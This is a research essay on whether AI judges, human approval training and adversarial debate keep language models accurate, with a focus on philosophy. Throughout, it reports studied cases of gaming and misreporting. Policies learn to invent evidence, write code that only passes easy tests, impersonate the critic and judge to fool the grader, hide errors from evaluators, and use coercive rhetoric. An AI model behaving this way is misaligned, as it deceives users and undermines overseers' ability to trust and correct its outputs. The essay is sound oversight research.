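There are some reasons to expect judges to do better on conceptual questions. The judges in these experiments were mostly small, and many had no chance to reason. Wang found that larger judges were fooled less than smaller ones in the same model family, and the strongest current models match expert ratings of arguments far better than those of 2024 did. An argument also shows more of what makes it good or bad than a numerical answer does. A judge has to add the numbers to tell whether 31 is the right total, but it can work out whether a report of a belief is a moral claim by thinking about the text. It can also look up factual premises to catch false ones.

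But other features of philosophy make the problem worse. Under Zhou's formula, a judge can overrate a policy most when the policy is usually wrong, and models may often be wrong in philosophy. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted its own counterexamples at a rate 28 points above the human raters' average of 32%, without any training on the verdicts. With such training, the gap could grow to 68 points under Zhou's formula.

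A policy's answers may also differ more in style than in substance. For example, a policy asked for an objection to utilitarianism might produce 16 versions of the trolley case. The judge's scores would then depend mostly on how well each version is written, as in the second row of the table. More varied sampling could help, but only if the judge gives high scores to good arguments that are unfamiliar.

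The remedies are weaker too. There is no final answer to commit to or vote on, and no answer key to show when to stop training. Judges trained on similar texts may also share opinions about which objections are standard.

The problem of AI judges rewarding plausible answers over correct ones probably carries over to tasks without checkable answers, because it requires only a judge with errors that a policy can learn to exploit. The size of the effect will probably differ. The 94% pass rate with 20% accuracy came from a small model working in a format that made it worse at maths, and there is no reason to expect the same figures from a frontier model writing philosophy.

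Experts could measure the effect directly with a version of Zhou's hidden anchor. A developer would train a policy on a judge's scores, stop at intervals, and have experts rate some of the highest-scoring arguments without knowing the scores or the stage of training. If the experts' ratings fell while the judge's rose, the policy would be exploiting the judge. Rating 50 arguments at five to fifteen minutes each would take one expert about 4 to 12.5 hours, which is practical for a few checkpoints.

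## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead people?

Training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people, but the best-known experiment on this had serious flaws. The danger is greatest when evaluators can't check an answer or the model can't work out the right one. Both problems are common with conceptual questions.

Human approval affects AI feedback because developers often fine-tune an AI judge on people's choices between answers, or pick the judge that agrees with people most often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a wrong but well-argued answer to a right but plain one. A preference model like the one in Constitutional AI would learn to score the wrong answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The model would be scored as correct when tested against the raters' choices, but training a policy on its scores would make the policy more likely to write the wrong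 answer.

### Reading and programming with time-limited evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that simulated human evaluation. Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one from a model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other from a model trained on general votes between chatbot answers. In the programming task, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest of a problem's tests. This stood in for human judgment, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests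 per program.

In the reading task, thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
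| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't just trying less hard.

Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers at once. After training, the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one argument about open-access publishing, it made up statistics that the evaluator then cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program it wrote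 for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer code made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than after training on the imitation rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

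### The missing story

A 2026 re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, cast doubt on the reading result. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, and reward again rose while accuracy fell. But each trained policy gave the same answer, either A or B depending on the policy, about 98% of the time.

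A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it found that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but not the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the judge couldn't have recognised it, making up convincing evidence was close to the best strategy available.

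Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the judge. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the judge's prompt. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out the text that had been missing. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but accuracy stopped falling even without it, so the new model or prompts must have mattered too. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more convincing.

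The re-examination leaves several results standing:

- Nobody repeated the human study, so it is still true that the trained models misled those evaluators. The dispute is over whether normal training would produce such models.
- Nobody reran the reading task with the task-specific reward. That result is probably no safer, because its judge never saw the story even while learning to judge.
- Nobody reran the programming task. Its code cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

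They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in production systems trained on users' reactions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the judge, because people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They added that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning, and that they had neither told the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. The point about time is reasonable, but the human evaluators had the story for three minutes and the judge never had it. It also doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, since any developer who wanted right answers would supply it. The original paper doesn't mention either choice. Its reading experiment is good evidence about training in which both the policy and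 the judge lack the information they need, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The programming result is more convincing, though less surprising. Rewarding a model for passing easy tests taught it to pass them, and evaluators who wrote easy tests missed its mistakes.

### Training for persuasion

Much larger experiments have tested what happens when developers optimise a model to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in total. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a political statement. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

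For their main post-training method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same kind of selection as picking the best of sixteen answers, and it didn't change the language model's weights.

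For two open-weight Llama models, selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Selection added less for commercial models, about 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.89 points but had no clear effect on persuasion, so training on persuasive text doesn't always make a model less accurate.

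The drop in accuracy from selection is small, but other changes that made models more persuasive reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed between the two versions, so this comparison can't show that training for approval was responsible.

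Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of opinion change, and once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones helped. Telling the largest Llama model to make things up produced more false claims but no clear gain in persuasion. The false claims most likely appear because a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones.

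That strategy works only if listeners don't penalise the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

### Why persuasion is different from approval

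Approval training rewards a policy when an evaluator accepts its answer, so if the evaluator is reasonably good, the policy can get a higher reward by changing its conclusion to the right one. Persuasion training fixes the conclusion beforehand and rewards the policy for moving someone towards it, so a policy that must argue for a false statement can't get a higher reward by admitting that it is false. The accuracy losses in the political experiment are therefore not a direct estimate of what approval training would do.

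Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, show how bad a pure persuasion reward can be. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

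$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting probability and $\mu_3$ the final one. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the defendant was guilty. With a juror who began at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the model with 4 billion parameters. Invented claims went from about one per trial to more than six.

The model that played the juror also audited the transcripts for invented evidence. It could apparently find fabrications when asked to look for them, but as a juror it still moved towards conviction. Wei and colleagues found that subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but also made the prosecutor considerably less persuasive. Teaching the prosecutor to recognise its own fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but hardly reduced its use of misaligned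 tactics.

Some rewards fall between the two kinds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These audiences could reject a message, but they were choosing what to buy or support rather than judging whether the message was accurate.

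Asking the policy for an objection to a philosophical argument also gives it a side to argue. The reward can still favour correctness if the judge scores how well the objection works rather than how far it shifts the judge's own opinion.

### When approval stops tracking correctness

Whether an evaluator can check the work matters even if that evaluator is otherwise rational. In Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an assistant installs software while a person sees only part of its log. If the person takes a log without error messages as a good sign, the assistant can earn more by hiding the errors than by leaving them visible. Lang and colleagues define the overestimate of a piece of work as

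$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G),$$

where $G$ is its true value and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value the person expects from what they can see. Training on the person's choices maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that if the resulting policy isn't truly the best one, it must inflate its apparent performance, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or do both.

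It also matters how often the policy is right to begin with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied questions in which the user states a false belief. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the belief, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes for it. The average of $e^{\beta r}$ is $m_1$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ over correcting answers, and $Z$ over all answers.

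Suppose agreeing answers earn 1, correcting answers earn 0, and $\beta = 1$. A model that agrees half the time will agree 73% of the time after training, while one that agrees 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%. If the rewards are reversed, the first model's rate falls to 27%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively prevents the problem, but this holds only under moderate pressure. With $\beta = 5$, the model that began at 1% would end up at 60%, so confidence slows the effect of a bad reward but can't hold it off indefinitely.

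Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions, comparing answers that agreed with a false belief with answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the false belief more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

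The corrected reading experiment fits this account, because the judge could check the story and the policy could find the answer. But Chandna and colleagues restored both copies of the story at the same time, so we can't tell from their runs how much each copy mattered.

### Conceptual questions

An evaluator can check an objection to utilitarianism without knowing whether the theory is true, but the LMCA experts needed some knowledge of philosophy and several minutes per objection. Most approval data comes from people with less time and less knowledge of philosophy. A hurried rater could easily accept the failed objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, as Claude Opus 4 did, and a judge trained on such ratings could learn to make the same mistake.

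Giving people more to read doesn't necessarily help them judge an answer if all of it argues for that answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), half of an AI's answers were right. Of the answers people accepted after reading the AI's reasoning or a summary of it, 42% to 44% were wrong, compared with the 50% expected if they had accepted answers at random. People who saw points for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often.

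Ratings of value judgments may also not reflect settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a view on the spot when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A judge trained on all the ratings would learn some of that inconsistency as if it were a moral standard.

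Whether the policy can be right depends on the task. If the task is to give a verdict on utilitarianism, the policy, much like the model with the shortened story, has read nothing that settles the question, so approval training will mostly change how it argues. The policy can be right when the task is to find an objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, because a good objection exists and a capable model will sometimes find it.

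A badly designed task can have no right answer. This would happen in the Counterexample Game if it required a counterexample to a sound definition. A policy trained on approval for such a task could earn its reward only by making a bad counterexample look good. Developers could let the policy reply that it has found no sound objection, but the judge would have to recognise when that reply is right. Otherwise, the policy might learn to give it every time.

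More capable models probably make approval training safer on tasks like the reading one, since they can read the whole story and usually answer the question. The benefit is less certain in philosophy, because a stronger model will find more good arguments, but an evaluator may also take longer to spot the flaws in its bad ones.

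## Does an opposing critic keep the judge accurate?

An opposing critic can keep an AI judge accurate for longer during training, at least on maths problems and when the critic has to be brief. In a Google DeepMind experiment published in August 2026, a policy trained with such a critic kept its accuracy gains, while one trained on the judge's verdicts alone lost accuracy. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on conceptual questions.

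### Rewarding the critic for winning

Evaluators are easier to mislead when everything they read argues for the answer, so debate training adds a critic. One player answers a question, the critic attacks the answer, and a frozen judge reads both and decides whether the answer is right. If the answer gets a reward of $r$, the critic gets $1-r$, so the critic can gain only by lowering the answer's reward.

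In self-critique, a model gets no reward for showing that its own answer is wrong and no penalty for approving a bad one. In debate, a critic that lets a wrong answer pass gives up reward it could have earned by exposing the mistake.

Suppose the policy writes the failed objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, and the judge would accept it in seven votes out of eight. The critic replies that a report of somebody's belief is not a moral claim, and the objection then gets only two votes. The policy's reward falls from 0.875 to 0.25, and the critic's reward is 0.75. But the critic would get the same reward for persuading the judge to reject the good objection. Debate therefore relies on true criticisms being more convincing than false ones.

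After training, developers keep only the policy's first answer and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead to better first answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, but most early experiments did not train the models to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and gave mixed results otherwise. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters, which earlier attempts had not found.

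### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on competition maths. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the validation problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, much as a new model might overtake the older model that judges it. The solver and critic could reason privately, but the judge saw only their visible text. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes.

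For each problem, the system picked either the critique turn or the solution turn to train. For the critique turn, the policy wrote one solution and several competing critiques of it. For the solution turn, the policy wrote several solutions and one critique of each. The researchers also trained one policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
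|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 0.7730 |

The share of the gap that debate closed is

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 45\%.$$

The gain is about two percentage points. The 45% is also uncertain, because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that run's real peak were 0.7585, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same gain would close 66% of the gap.

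It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Stopping late would leave the policy's accuracy close to 0.7474 with debate, but well below 0.7263 with the judge alone.

The researchers tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. It equals

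$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $q$ is the share of all answers that it accepts. Imagine 100 answers, 73 of them right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.59. If it comes to accept 24 of the wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 82% to 94% and its MCC falls to 0.13. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

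One problem from late in the judge-only training shows how the policy fooled the judge. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The policy assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and go first, which leaves $2^7 = 128$ possibilities for the other seven letters. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities, so the right total is

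$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The policy padded its solution with remarks written as if by the critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws" (the prompts call the critic Bob). The judge accepted 128. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained such impersonations. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

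Debate training didn't produce these impersonations, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step. In one debate, the policy gave a minimum value for an expression. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no numbers could reach that value, because an equation that had to have three positive roots had only one real root. The judge ruled against the policy.

Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. Two remedies that needed less compute did worse than the judge alone. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell when the policy had to write short numbered steps.

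### How the critic exploits the judge

Debate failed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, which exploited the judge's preference for longer text. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully explain the collapse, but a critic that wins against both right and wrong answers gives the solver little to learn from.

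The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. This was enough to produce the main result, but it did not make the critic honest. Some critiques identified real gaps, while others raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. The researchers also describe critics using bold type and capital letters and telling the judge to reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". One prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

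The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, the judge couldn't reason privately and had to explain its verdict in fewer than fifty words. Critics then made up quotations from the solutions, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the normal judge, although the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

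A critic may fail to persuade the judge even when it can identify correct solutions. In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy for the critic to learn from.

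A 150-word limit would probably be a bigger problem for critics in philosophy than in maths. A critic can easily explain in 150 words that a report of Aunt Dahlia's belief is not a moral claim. It is harder to show that an essay uses "freedom" in one sense in its premises and another in its conclusion, because the critic would have to identify both passages, separate the two senses and explain why the argument fails on either reading. The critic could work this out in private, but the judge would see only the 150 words. The limit also favours objections that are quick to state, and spurious ones like those in the Counterexample Game can take longer to answer than to make. Raising the limit has a drawback too, since critics with 150 words were already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

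Similar tricks also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge. The opponent's text was also the same with and without the device, so an opponent that pointed out the trick might have reduced its effect.

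### Why other experiments give different results

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar training experiment that another team ran at about the same time. That team trained Qwen3-30B on easier maths problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics had learned to attack everything in harsh language. In a four-turn version, they first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

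Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because harshness or leniency does no harm if it affects every solution to a problem equally. The judge only has to keep ranking right solutions above wrong ones.

Differences in setup probably explain much of the contrast with the DeepMind result. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the team restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The critics could also write several hundred words, far more than DeepMind allowed.

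Disagreement is sharper over whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, simulated training in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The group then selected the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered its ratings most.

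On the coding problems, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. With an ordinary critic, it raised accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques added almost no further improvement. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques generally helped much more than using the harshest critique.

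In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because choosing the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does, and it treats each problem separately. A policy in training can learn one trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. The DeepMind experiments give some support to this explanation, since learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning maths did.

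One of Arcadia's examples shows that a winning critique can itself be wrong. The problem concerns the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. One solution's formula gave 6 for a simple case with two endpoints. A critic that also calculated 6 failed to refute it, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right figure is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first endpoint and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was therefore right to reject the solution, but it relied on a critique that had also miscalculated.

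Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critique helps a judge that can already see the whole problem (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). They used fixed models and a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added maths. The table uses macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers.

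| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Judge sees only the answer | Judge also sees one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
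| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate. But their baseline is a judge that has read both the answer and the solver's defence of it, and that defence made some judges too agreeable. Compared with a judge that sees only the answer, which is closer to ordinary RLAIF, a critique clearly helped in four pairings. Further rounds of argument made little difference for the stronger models.

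The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it read only the solver's case, but in only 31% when it read a debate. The researchers acknowledge that even the judges that improved may have been mostly copying a better-informed critic.

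One commenter fairly objected that a critic that can agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system and doesn't test adversarial debate. These results show how useful a cooperative critic can be, but DeepMind's critic stopped cooperating once its reward depended on winning.

A small experiment on legal arguments found no benefit from competition. Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, rewarded one model for arguments that survived an opponent's attack and trained another without an opponent. In a blind comparison, an AI judge preferred the first model's arguments 28 times and the second's 29 times, with nine ties. A rerun with a stronger opponent ended 32 to 32. However, the reward hardly measured survival, because it depended on citations that overlapped with a list of correct authorities. A good opponent cites different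 authorities that support the other side, so the attacks barely affected the score.

### Disputes without a decisive objection

In the theory behind debate, a weak judge can oversee a strong model because the solver and critic break a hard question into easier ones. The solver divides its claim into smaller claims, the critic picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle.

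Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose the solver says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so the solver must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the supposedly supportive papers will find a misreported one with probability

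$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

But if the solver says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn it, and the critic may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the critic win by showing that a single error would overturn the argument. They prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for the judge's verdicts. Practice may also fall short of the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a related protocol and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

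Many philosophical arguments are fragile in this way. The conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline depends on both of its premises, and a longer argument might depend on five. If a judge assesses each premise correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time.

The theory also assumes that the judge can settle the smallest claims. In the Aunt Dahlia case, a good judge can, because careful readers agree that a report of a belief is not a moral claim. The dispute about the person born without legs doesn't reduce to a claim that careful readers agree on, so after more rounds of debate the judge would still have to decide how compelling the comparison is. Its verdict would then depend on its own leanings, and training would teach the policy to appeal to them.

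Debate could also teach a policy to raise its reward by making vaguer claims. In maths, the policy has to commit to a number, but an essay can conclude that utilitarianism has both strengths and weaknesses, which gives a critic little to refute. To prevent this, the judge would have to reward an essay's substance as well as its ability to withstand attack.

Conceptual arguments may be easier to judge in one respect, because a judge that rates arguments can stop once it understands the flaw. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final number was right, so after finding a bad step it still had to work out the answer itself. An opposing critic may also be more valuable for conceptual arguments, because the judge can rarely be made to commit to its own answer first, a method that worked well in maths.

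Recent tests on factual questions suggest that the effect of debate depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while questioning a single advocate didn't help. An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

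Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on tasks without an answer key by training a small policy with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the reward, as a stand-in for the truth. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Its results would also need checking, because a policy trained against smaller reasoning judges has already fooled a stronger judge that was kept out of its reward. For conceptual questions, experts could check the results by rating answers from a debate-trained policy and a judge-only policy without knowing which policy wrote each answer. Answers from late in training would be the most informative, because by then DeepMind's judge-only policy had lost accuracy and its debate-trained policy had not.
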